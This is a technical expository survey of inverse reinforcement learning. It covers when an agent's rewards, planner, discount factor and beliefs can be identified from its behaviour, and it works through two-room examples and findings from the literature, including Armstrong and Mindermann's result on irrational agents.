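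An agent's patience is harder to measure than how a door behaves. Suppose the observer believes that the less patient agent has γ = 0.3, when the true value is 0.1. A reward of 0 for staying in A, −0.5 for moving to B, 1.5 for staying in B and 2 for leaving fits both records exactly, so the observer can't detect the error from them. But an observer who used this reward would wrongly expect a perfect agent to give up on the one-in-five door. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in a toy task with two experts. Every pair of discount factors on a fine grid gave a unique reward that reproduced the experts' behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards worked badly in new tasks. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors fitted.

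An observer cannot identify some rewards, however many settings they try. The coin toss that determined the wallpaper did not depend on the agent's actions, so a bonus for blue wallpaper never affected the agent's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of experts is not enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather or a stock market does for most people.

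An observer may still be able to predict behaviour in such cases. If watching the agent in a third environment would rule out no further rewards, every reward that fits its behaviour in the first two already predicts what the agent will do in the third. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 states in which wind pushes the agent. After they used four experts, each facing a different mix of winds, further experts ruled out no more rewards. The reward they recovered was not the true one, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new mix of winds.

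### Experiments the observer designs

An experimenter who can redesign the environment can learn much more about an agent's reward than one who waits for the environment to change. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider perfect agents whose reward depends only on the state. Their algorithm first finds the best and worst states by pairing up the states and letting the agent choose, within each pair, whether to stay where it is for ever or move to the other. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates.

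The algorithm then measures every other state against those two. Suppose the house has a third room, C, with a reward of 0.3. From C the agent may stay forever or take a door that leads permanently to B with probability p and to A otherwise. A perfect agent takes the door if p is above 0.3. It accepts at 0.5, refuses at 0.25 and accepts at 0.375, and each choice halves the range in which the reward of C can lie. Ten choices bring the range below 0.001. Since one experiment can offer every state its own gamble, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. Sixteen states take about 18 experiments: four to find the best state, four to find the worst and ten for the gambles.

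This procedure recovers everything about such a reward that any experiment could. No experiment on a perfect agent can determine the reward's scale or an added constant, which Amin and Singh regard as a choice of units, like dollars or cents. Experiments also cannot rule out a constant reward, because it fits all behaviour.

Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also study the case where the experimenter must choose from a limited list of environments. They recommend always picking the environment that is sure to rule out the most rewards. This needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. In one of their mazes, an agent that normally heads for square x prefers square y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the reward at x.

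They also tried to infer rewards from single mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best combination of maze and settings produced an error of more than 5 on at least one square.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to noisy agents and limited data. The observer first watches the expert in each available environment in turn. Once the observer has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are most uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations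 than the methods it was compared with. It assumes that the observer knows β and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If β is wrong, an error remains that is proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum.

### What assumptions can replace

When no second setting is available, an observer can assume something about the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, staying in A and moving from A must earn the same. For the β = 2 agent this means 0.5 − 0.5d = 0, so d is 1 and a single record yields the original reward. Rolland and colleagues note that this works in exactly the environments where a change of discount factor would have identified the reward. But if the agent dislikes going through the door, as it does under the shaped reward, the observer would still wrongly infer the original reward.

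The economists' convention of fixing one action's reward in each state is sensible if the action is something like buying nothing. If an observer of the two rooms fixes the reward for staying at zero, the 73% record gives a reward of 1 for moving to B and −1 for leaving it. This reward predicts that the agent will move from A 86% of the time at γ = 0.1, but the correct figure is 55%. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the economists' convention as a case of a more general one, which fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. They acknowledge that it selects one reward from a class that fits equally well.

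Limiting the reward to a few features can help even when part of the state changes on its own. Rolland and colleagues studied a model firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, they needed a rank of 799, but two settings gave only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, two settings were enough to recover the weights exactly. This left no unknown additive constant, because no weighted sum of these three quantities is constant. If the firm also cared about something outside the list, such as its reputation, the three weights would have to account for that too.

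A deadline can substitute for a second setting. On the last step nothing comes later, so the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward. On that step, an agent in room A with β = 2 would move half the time under the original reward but only 12% of the time under the shaped reward. The agent's choice one step earlier shows how much it values being in each room next. By Cao and colleagues' result, two steps starting from A are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the observer knows when the task ends and what the agent receives afterwards.

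In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied tasks like this as graphs, in which each point is a state paired with an action and each arrow is a possible next step. If each action has only one possible result and the agent has an entropy bonus, we can always infer from its behaviour how much more it values one complete path than another from the same start. Splitting these totals into rewards for single steps requires enough variety among the paths. Cao and colleagues show that a task has enough variety if the deadline is long enough and the agent can reach every state and return to its starting state by loops whose lengths share no common factor above 1. Staying in A is a loop of length one, so the two rooms meet this condition.

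If the rooms had two doors and the agent could never stay put, every loop would have an even length. An agent that started in A would be there on every second step whatever it did, so an extra reward for being in A would not change its behaviour. Kim and colleagues also give a counterexample in which every action leads to a random state. The agent's choices then don't affect where it goes, so a reward that is 10 higher in one state doesn't change its behaviour either.

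### Rules that pick one reward

Several rewards usually remain even with these observations and assumptions, so an algorithm needs a selection rule to choose which one to return. The rule does not identify the agent's reward, because the behaviour fits the rejected rewards just as well.

Ng and Russell's preference for the widest margin is one such rule, known as *maximum margin*. Amin and Singh extend it to several environments and describe any such objective as heuristic. They point out that a second experiment can rule out the reward the rule chose after the first experiment.

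*Maximum-entropy* IRL assumes that an agent follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, multiplied by the probability of the path's state transitions. In effect, this picks the logarithm of the policy as the reward. In the two rooms, it predicts that the agent will keep moving from A 73% of the time at γ = 0.1. Kim and colleagues add that in a random environment the formula may describe behaviour that no agent could produce, because it raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good choices.

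A third option is to average all the rewards that fit the behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives formulas for this average. Suppose the two rooms have rewards between −1 and 1, with all pairs equally likely in advance. If a perfect agent goes to B, the observer can rule out every pair in which A is worth more, and the average of the rest is −1/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The observed policy is also optimal under the average reward, because the conditions on the reward are linear. But the average depends on how likely the observer thought each reward was beforehand, which the agent's behaviour does not determine.

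### Short records, imperfect experts and opponents

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to choose one reward from the many that could explain an expert's behaviour. They prove how quickly an estimate from a finite record of that behaviour approaches the chosen reward. They state that choosing one reward does not remove the ambiguity. Their bound limits only the estimate's distance from the chosen reward, which may itself be far from what the expert wants.

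An error in the inferred reward also carries over when someone uses that reward in a new environment. The obvious procedure estimates the reward from the old environment, then plans in the new one as though the estimate were exact. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes the part of the final error that grows in direct proportion to one of the first-stage errors. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported their theory. But both procedures use the same normalisation of the reward, so neither corrects a false one.

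Experts may also fall short of their own standards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a known upper limit on each expert's shortfall and keep only the rewards under which every expert stays within its limit. For example, an agent that starts in A and paces between the rooms collects 0.67, while the best policy collects 1. Suppose the observer knows that the agent's shortfall is at most 0.33, and that the rewards of the two rooms are not negative and add up to 1. The reward in A then cannot exceed 0.75, because otherwise staying there would beat pacing by more than 0.33.

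Adding experts can only shrink the set, and a varied group can identify the rewards that fit optimal behaviour even if none of its members is close to optimal. By contrast, maximum-entropy and ranking methods in some cases keep a fixed error however good the experts are. But if the observer sets the limit on an expert's shortfall too low, the procedure may rule out the true reward.

In a game, what an agent does also depends on its opponent. Suppose rangers always patrol the north of a park and a poacher always goes south. The rangers cannot tell whether the poacher is avoiding them or finds more animals there, so they do not know where the poacher would go if they moved. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that in some games no amount of data from one fixed strategy is enough to choose a good strategy.

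They address this by having the first player vary its strategy to learn what the second wants. After K rounds, its loss is roughly proportional to 1/√K, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for Villin and colleagues' single expert.

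## When the agent's rationality is also unknown

Watching an agent in a second setting narrows down its reward only if the observer knows how the agent plans. Suppose the observer of the two rooms doesn't, and sees the agent always move from A to B and stay there. The agent may want to be in B and be good at getting there, or it may want to be in A and always pick the worst available action.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward, and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. All of these pairs are compatible with the agent in the two rooms:

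| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the total reward | 1 in B, 0 in A |
| Minimises the total reward | −1 in B, 0 in A |
| Moves from A and stays in B, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | 1 for moving from A or staying in B, otherwise 0 |
| Takes the smallest immediate reward | −1 for moving from A or staying in B, otherwise 0 |

The agent that minimises its reward is the one that wants A and fails to get it, since adding 1 to its reward everywhere gives 1 in A and 0 in B. The planner that ignores its reward is a reflex, and would fit the behaviour equally well with any other reward. This proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

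Observing the agent in more settings does not help. If the observer changes the discount factor, jams the door or adds a third room, an agent that minimises −R still makes the same choices as one that maximises R. A reflex can also have an entry for every setting the observer tries.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose the reward for each step can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and a helper starts in A, moves to B and stays there for one step. If both steps earned −1 and staying in A earned 1 per step, the helper would get −2 when it could have got 2. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

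### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer could likewise give each pair of planner and reward a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies both. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not solve the problem either.

Take the simplest compatible pair. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. Then add an instruction to follow that policy whatever the reward is, and set the reward to zero. The result is the reflex pair. If these additions take c bits, then

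K(reflex, zero reward) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

A similar argument covers planners that look only at the immediate reward. The program for the policy now defines a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes, and the planner needs only a short loop to find the action with the largest reward.

The opposite reward is even easier to construct, because it takes only a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner. Making the same two changes again restores the original pair, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other.

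How much this matters depends on c. With c = 20, the simplest pair could still be a million times as probable as the reflex. But the two minus signs may take only three bits, in which case the odds in favour of the true reward over its opposite would be at most 8 to 1, and observing more behaviour would not improve them.

Like the length of the interpreter, c depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, the theorem would fail in a language designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the true human planner and reward, and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the steps above add few bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this condition, but defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

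The word "reflex" can also mislead, because the shortest program for a chess computer's policy may be a search for winning moves that includes both the goal and the planning. The reflex pair would then contain the same search under a different label, much as the interpreter turned an agent into a device.

Orseau and colleagues hoped to deal with the interpreter by penalising programs for their running time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not remove the degenerate pairs. The reflex doesn't use its reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The planner that takes the largest immediate reward would be slower if it had to run the policy once for each action it compares. If it can read the program that computes the reward, however, it can find the policy inside, run it once and take the action it returns.

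Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the reflex with its zero reward, but not a mixture that uses the reflex in some situations and the immediate-reward planner in others. It also would not exclude the pair with both signs reversed, which divides the complexity in the same way as the original pair.

### Is the true pair more complicated?

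The argument so far leaves open whether the true human pair is the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that it is not, but they offer this only as a conjecture.

The argument begins with how much detail a full account of human error would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. An account of this bias would have to state how strong it is for each person and each product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a complete policy already specifies what each person would pay in every case, so the conjecture holds only if dividing the behaviour into preferences and errors takes further information.

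Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people differ in how they divide behaviour into preferences and errors. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Philosophers and economists have also failed to find a simple rule for separating preferences from errors.

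Disagreement suggests extra information is needed, but it does not show how much. Picking one of a thousand equally reasonable accounts of a person would take only ten more bits. The conjecture is more convincing if such choices accumulate across the many situations in a person's life, which seems likely but is hard to measure. The result about the opposite reward does not depend on the conjecture and is more worrying for a helper.

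### One planner for many tasks

People probably plan in much the same way for similar tasks. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn an agent's planner from many tasks at once. Assuming a shared planner is not enough, because an agent that minimises −R fits every task. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

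The simulated agents moved around random 14 by 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent planned perfectly. The others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby rewards, planned around that temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each agent also had a noisy version, for a total of 12.

The first method learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 tasks. To score each method, Shah and colleagues gave the inferred reward to an optimal planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

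| Treatment of the planner | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learn it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn it, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn it with neither aid | 3% |

The network that learned with neither aid predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the same network when it started from an optimal planner. The unaided network had learned a planner and a reward that together fit the behaviour well, but the reward was almost useless on its own, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

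Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. For the optimal agent, an exact planner recovered 98% of the maximum reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered 87%. But this comparison favours the exact planner, because it correctly assumed that the agent was optimal. Over all 12 agents the exact planner averaged 72%, and it fell to 9% for two of the noisy ones. These results don't show how well learning would work on real people, who may have different biases in different kinds of task.

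### Modelling a named bias

An observer who knows what bias to expect can include it in the planner. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2016 for biases that included hyperbolic discounting, which usually means dividing a reward by 1 + k × delay instead of multiplying it by γ for each step of delay.

With k = 0.2 per day, $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available at once and the $110 is worth only $91.67, so the person takes the $100. Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal, because one extra day always multiplies the value by the same γ.

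Among Shah and colleagues' agents, a *naive* hyperbolic discounter sets off for a large reward but stops at a small one when it passes close by. A *sophisticated* discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An observer who assumed ordinary discounting might conclude that the naive agent valued the small reward most and that the sophisticated agent disliked something on the short route.

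This method avoids inferring the opposite reward, −R, because the observer chooses to consider only planners with plausible human biases. These do not include a planner that always does the worst thing, so −R is excluded before the observer sees any behaviour.

The list may also leave out the bias that caused the behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer whose only model of error is hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

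### Assumptions people share

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a likely goal or a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of them.

In a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong links this to Dennett's intentional stance. People take that stance to predict behaviour, but a helper wants to know someone's preferences to satisfy them. Armstrong thinks the two tasks seem alike because people do both with the same "empathy machine", which models others as similar to oneself. People can use it with little effort, but a full description of it would be long. An observer without it could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational, and Armstrong says this observer "would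 not be wrong".

The commenter Veedrac objected that a person is a physical thing as well as a function from situations to actions. A temperature scale on which larger numbers mean colder would be as simple as the usual one, but some objects would still be hotter than others. In Veedrac's view, the theorem shows that there are many ways to model preferences, but not that preferences are subjective. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any particular set of preferences in us.

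An example from Armstrong's own work with Mindermann gives Veedrac's objection some support. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice may want the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. She calls. Her call could come from a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, or from one that estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half.

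Anyone who could read the program would know which she wanted, even though her action is the same either way. This evidence still depends on assumptions, because the reader must know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and nothing in a brain comes with such a label.

### Giving credit for competence

Vanessa Kosoy suggests favouring goals that are simple and that the agent achieves unusually well. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy wrote with Alexander Appel, measures a program's intelligence by how rarely a random policy would do at least as well. If π* is the agent's policy, U is a utility function and π is a policy drawn at random from some distribution ξ, the measure is

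g = −log₂ P(U(π) ≥ U(π*))

Kosoy uses the same probability to infer the agent's utility function:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(U(π) ≥ U(π*))

Each goal therefore gains g bits for the agent's success at it and loses K(U) bits for its own length.

Suppose a coin toss decides where the agent in the two rooms starts, and ξ makes the four deterministic policies equally likely. If the reward is in B, going there and staying is the best policy. One random policy in four does as well, so g = 2 bits. Under the opposite reward it is the worst policy, so every random policy does at least as well and g = 0. If both rewards are equally long to state, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the original. A reward of zero also has g = 0, but it is shorter to state, so it might still be the most probable in such a small task.

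In a larger task, success counts for much more. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, deterministic policies. If no other policy does as well as the agent's at reaching a certain square, that goal gains 200 bits for success, while stating it might take 20. The opposite goal gains no bits for success.

A desire to do exactly what the agent did would also gain 200 bits, even if the agent sometimes made mistakes on the way to its real goal. If all policies are equally likely and the record is long enough, this desire could therefore score higher than the real goal. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ, which makes policies with short descriptions more likely. A desire to copy the policy then gains about as many bits for success as it loses for length.

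But the real goal also gains less. "Do whatever is best for U" is a short program, so a random policy matches even a perfect agent with probability at least 2^(−K(U) − c), where c is the length of a program that plans perfectly. No goal can therefore gain more than c bits once its length is subtracted. The interpreter set the same limit on the comparison between agents and devices.

The formula favours R over −R because it assumes that the agent is competent. If the agent wanted to be in A but always chose the worst action, the observer would still infer that it wanted B. Kosoy's method is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it adds the kind of assumption they say an observer needs. The assumption is weaker than optimality, since the agent only has to do better than most random policies. But it would fail for the man who means to save for retirement and never does.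 He is much better at spending his money now than at preparing for old age, so the formula would favour spending as his goal.

### Mistaken models of the planner

Skalse and Abate look for exact conditions on how far an agent can depart from a standard model before the inference goes wrong. In the example of the two rooms, some errors are harmless and others are not.

An error in β is harmless to an observer who just wants to rank policies, because it only rescales the reward.

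The Boltzmann model can also be wrong about the noise. For the earlier agent that makes mistakes 5% of the time whatever the stakes, the model gets the size of the reward wrong, but the agent's most frequent action in each state is still optimal under the inferred reward. This identifies the best action as long as the agent usually takes it. The naive discounter doesn't meet that condition, because it regularly stops at the smaller reward.

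A small error in the discount factor can do more damage. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 receives 0 for staying in A, −50 for moving to B, 51 for staying in B and 101 for leaving it. This is the original reward with potential shaping, so the agent goes to B and stays there. An observer who believed γ was 0.49 would calculate that an agent with this reward should stay in A and leave B. After seeing the agent do the opposite, the observer would rule out the agent's true reward.

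The example depends on large rewards that nearly cancel. If the observer knew that the reward depended only on the room, the same mistake about γ would only change the inferred difference between the rooms from 1 to 1.02. An assumption that narrows down the possible rewards can therefore also limit the error caused by a mistake about the planner.

An observer's mistakes about the environment can look like the agent's preferences. Suppose the door from A opens only one time in five, but the observer thinks it always works. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 2 and the original reward tries the door 58% of the time, instead of 73%. If the observer knew that staying earned 0 in A and 1 in B, it would infer a penalty of 0.67 for moving to B. A helper that later learned the truth about the door but kept this inferred reward would calculate that repeated attempts were not worth the penalty, and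 would leave the agent in A.

The observer may also be wrong about which options the agent had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found in 2020 that this mistake can be catastrophic.

An agent's irrationality can make its goal easier to infer if the observer models that irrationality correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer can't tell from its choice which reward it prefers. An optimistic agent risks the hole for the larger reward. An observer who knows the agent is optimistic can tell which reward it values more, while one who assumes it is rational may conclude that the reward is large enough to justify the danger.

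## When the agent's beliefs are also unknown

An observer who doesn't know what an agent believes can often explain the same choice by a strong desire or by an optimistic belief. The agent that risked the hole may have valued the reward highly or thought it was unlikely to fall in.

Take a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.2. Carrying the umbrella costs her 1 in inconvenience if the day stays dry and nothing if it rains. Going without costs her 10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. An observer who assumes that she puts the chance at 0.5 can still explain her choice by changing the costs:

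| Account | Chance of rain | Umbrella on a dry day | No umbrella in rain | Expected cost with | Expected cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hers | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 |
| The observer's | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 |

If utility may depend on the state of the world, an observer can explain the same choices with different beliefs. Suppose the agent assigns probability p(s) to state s and utility u(s) to an option's outcome in that state. The observer can instead assume any probability q(s) that is positive wherever p(s) is positive, and change the utility to u(s) × p(s)/q(s). Multiplying this utility by q(s) gives p(s) × u(s) again, so every option keeps its expected utility.

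Watching her respond to evidence doesn't help the observer tell the two accounts apart. Suppose dark clouds are three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. When she sees them, her probability of rain rises to 43%, and the observer's version of it rises to 75%. The expected loss is then 0.57 for carrying the umbrella and 4.29 for going without on her account, and 0.4 and 3 on the observer's. Going without has 7.5 times the expected loss of carrying it on both accounts, so they predict the same choice. Bayes' rule multiplies p and q by the same likelihoods, so the expected losses on the two accounts differ only in scale.

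A forecast is more useful if she adopts its probability as her own. If the forecast is a 20% chance of rain, she will carry the umbrella when her costs are 1 and 10, but leave it at home when they are 1.6 and 4. The observer then has to know that she adopted the figure, which is itself a fact about her beliefs.

### Savage's assumption and two alternatives

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as though she assigned a probability to each event and a utility to each outcome, and maximised expected utility. The probabilities are unique because his theorem assigns utility to outcomes alone, so an outcome has the same utility in every state.

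With that assumption, an observer can measure beliefs with bets. Suppose the woman is indifferent between winning $4 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry, and that her utility is proportional to money for such small sums. If p is her probability of rain, then 4p = 1 − p, so p is 0.2. But she may like to spend her winnings at an outdoor market, which makes a dollar worth four times as much to her on a dry day. Then 4p = 4(1 − p), so p is 0.5.

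An agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms while valuing every dollar more on dry days than on wet ones. The axioms require her to rank prizes in the same order whatever the weather and, of two events, to prefer betting on the same one whatever the prize, and she can still do both. Her choices therefore do not show that her utility is independent of the state. The observer assumes that independence by convention.

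In 1983 the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind replaced the convention with a second kind of evidence, the preferences a person would have if the states had given probabilities. They required these preferences to be consistent with her actual ones. The woman might say, for example, that she would be indifferent about the umbrella if she knew that the chance of rain was 1 in 11. Her costs must then be in the ratio 10 to 1, rather than 4 to 1.6, which would make her indifferent at 2 in 7. If a rich enough set of her actual choices shows that going without the umbrella has 2.5 times the expected cost of taking it, dividing by 10 gives odds of 1 to 4 on rain, or a probability of 0.2. This recovers her belief, but it relies on what she says she would do in an imagined situation, which a record of behaviour does not contain.

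Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, does not separate states from outcomes at all. A person has a probability P and a desirability D for every proposition, including propositions about her own acts, and the desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways it could be true. Her preferences leave one number, c, undetermined. If desirabilities are measured from an average of zero, the alternatives are

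P'(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × D(X))

D'(X) = D(X) / (1 + c × D(X))

The product of probability and desirability stays the same, as it did with the umbrella. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of −4, and dry weather a desirability of 1, has the same preferences as someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −1.6, and dry weather a desirability of 1.6. (Here c is −0.375.) There is much less freedom than before, because the same c must apply to every proposition and no probability may become negative. This freedom disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

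Jeffrey's theory gets this far because it uses more than choices. For instance, it uses a preference for dry weather over rain, although nobody can choose the weather. McGregor and colleagues do not assume access to preferences because, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, they hold that an observer can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only by knowing its beliefs, and its beliefs only by knowing what it values.

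### Beliefs about where actions lead

The same exchange occurs in the two rooms. Suppose an agent with β = 2 and γ = 0.5 takes the better action 58% of the time in each room. It may receive a reward of 1/3 in B and believe that the door always works, or receive a reward of 1 and believe that the door opens one time in five from either side. On both accounts, the better action is worth 1/6 more than the other in each room. If someone convinces the agent that the door always works, its behaviour will stay the same on the first account, but on the second it will take the better action 73% of the time.

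An observer who knew that the reward was 1 could calculate the agent's belief. If the agent thinks the door from A opens with probability b, moving is worth b/(1 + b) more than staying. The 58% implies a difference of 1/6, so b is 1/5.

In that calculation, the agent could be wrong about only one thing in room A. In general, describing an agent's beliefs takes far more numbers than describing its behaviour. On the grid of 100 squares, a policy has 300 numbers, while beliefs about where each move leads have 39,600. So even an observer who knows the reward exactly has to restrict the beliefs in some way.

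Rawat and Rust describe a case where both steps are reasonable. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could take the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they assumed that the beliefs had a fairly simple form. If a player were also saving energy for the next set, the first assumption would be false, and the effect of saving energy would appear in the analysis as a mistaken belief about serving.

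Economists more often assume the beliefs and infer the reward, as the earlier sections did. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. That decision depends on what the reader expects the next chapter to contain. Because those expectations would be very hard to write down, Lee and colleagues substituted the chapters that actually followed. They also set the reward for stopping to zero. If a reader stops because she wrongly expects a dull chapter, their method would underestimate how much she values the story.

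The discount factor can be unknown too. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that choices can identify it if the reward meets certain restrictions and the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities.

### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

An observer who can look inside a system might hope to find its beliefs there. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets out conditions under which a machine's internal states can count as beliefs. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state. The agent receives sensor readings that depend on the state, and it has to act on the probability it assigns to each possible state.

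Their machine has a set of internal states, a rule for moving between them when an input arrives, and an output fixed by the current state. The observer knows all of this, then proposes a POMDP and a map from each internal state to a probability distribution over the POMDP's hidden states. Two conditions have to hold:

- When an input arrives, the machine must move to a state whose assigned belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
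- In every state, the machine's output must be the best action for the assigned belief.

Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent. In their example, from a problem Edward Sondik solved in 1978, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. If the number is 0.5 and the input is 1, the machine's rule changes the number to 0.648. In Sondik's problem, the action the machine has just taken leads to hidden state 1 with probability 0.45, and an input of 1 occurs 90% of the time in state 1 and 40% of the time in state 2. Bayes' rule therefore gives 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648, the same number the machine's rule produces.

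The conditions do not refer to the machine's actual world. Its beliefs must be consistent with one another, but they may all be false. The reward also exists only in the interpretation, since the machine never receives it. If the machine receives an input that the assigned belief ruled out, it can do anything and still meet the conditions.

These conditions exclude some interpretations, because an arbitrary map from states to beliefs will usually violate Bayes' rule at the first input. They also exclude any system that only approximates Bayes' rule, probably including people and animals. But they do not exclude the earlier two-entry table. Suppose it has one internal state for "I have just seen A" and another for "I have just seen B", and we interpret each as certainty about which room it is in. The beliefs then update correctly, and moving from A and staying in B are the best actions for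 an agent that wants to be in B. So even an observer who knows the whole mechanism can attribute a goal to a reflex.

### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

McGregor and colleagues ignore the system's internals and describe its behaviour as a *transducer*. A transducer gives a probability for each possible output, then becomes another transducer once an output and an input have occurred. They treat a policy as a transducer that receives sensor values and produces actions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) contains the proofs.

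A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that receives actions and produces sensor values, along with a signal for success or failure at each step that the agent need not be able to see. The agent's goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. If a system's policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, an observer may attribute that teleo-environment to the system as its state of mind. The teleo-environment contains both the system's goal and its beliefs about its surroundings, and there is no general way to separate the two.

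The state of mind we attribute to an agent has to change as it acts and observes. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. Its first step succeeds 90% of the time and leads to situation X, and otherwise fails and leads to situation Y. Its next step succeeds only if it takes action a in X or action b in Y, and it can't tell which situation it is in. It should choose b, because in X it has already succeeded, so b raises the chance of at least one success from 90% to 100%.

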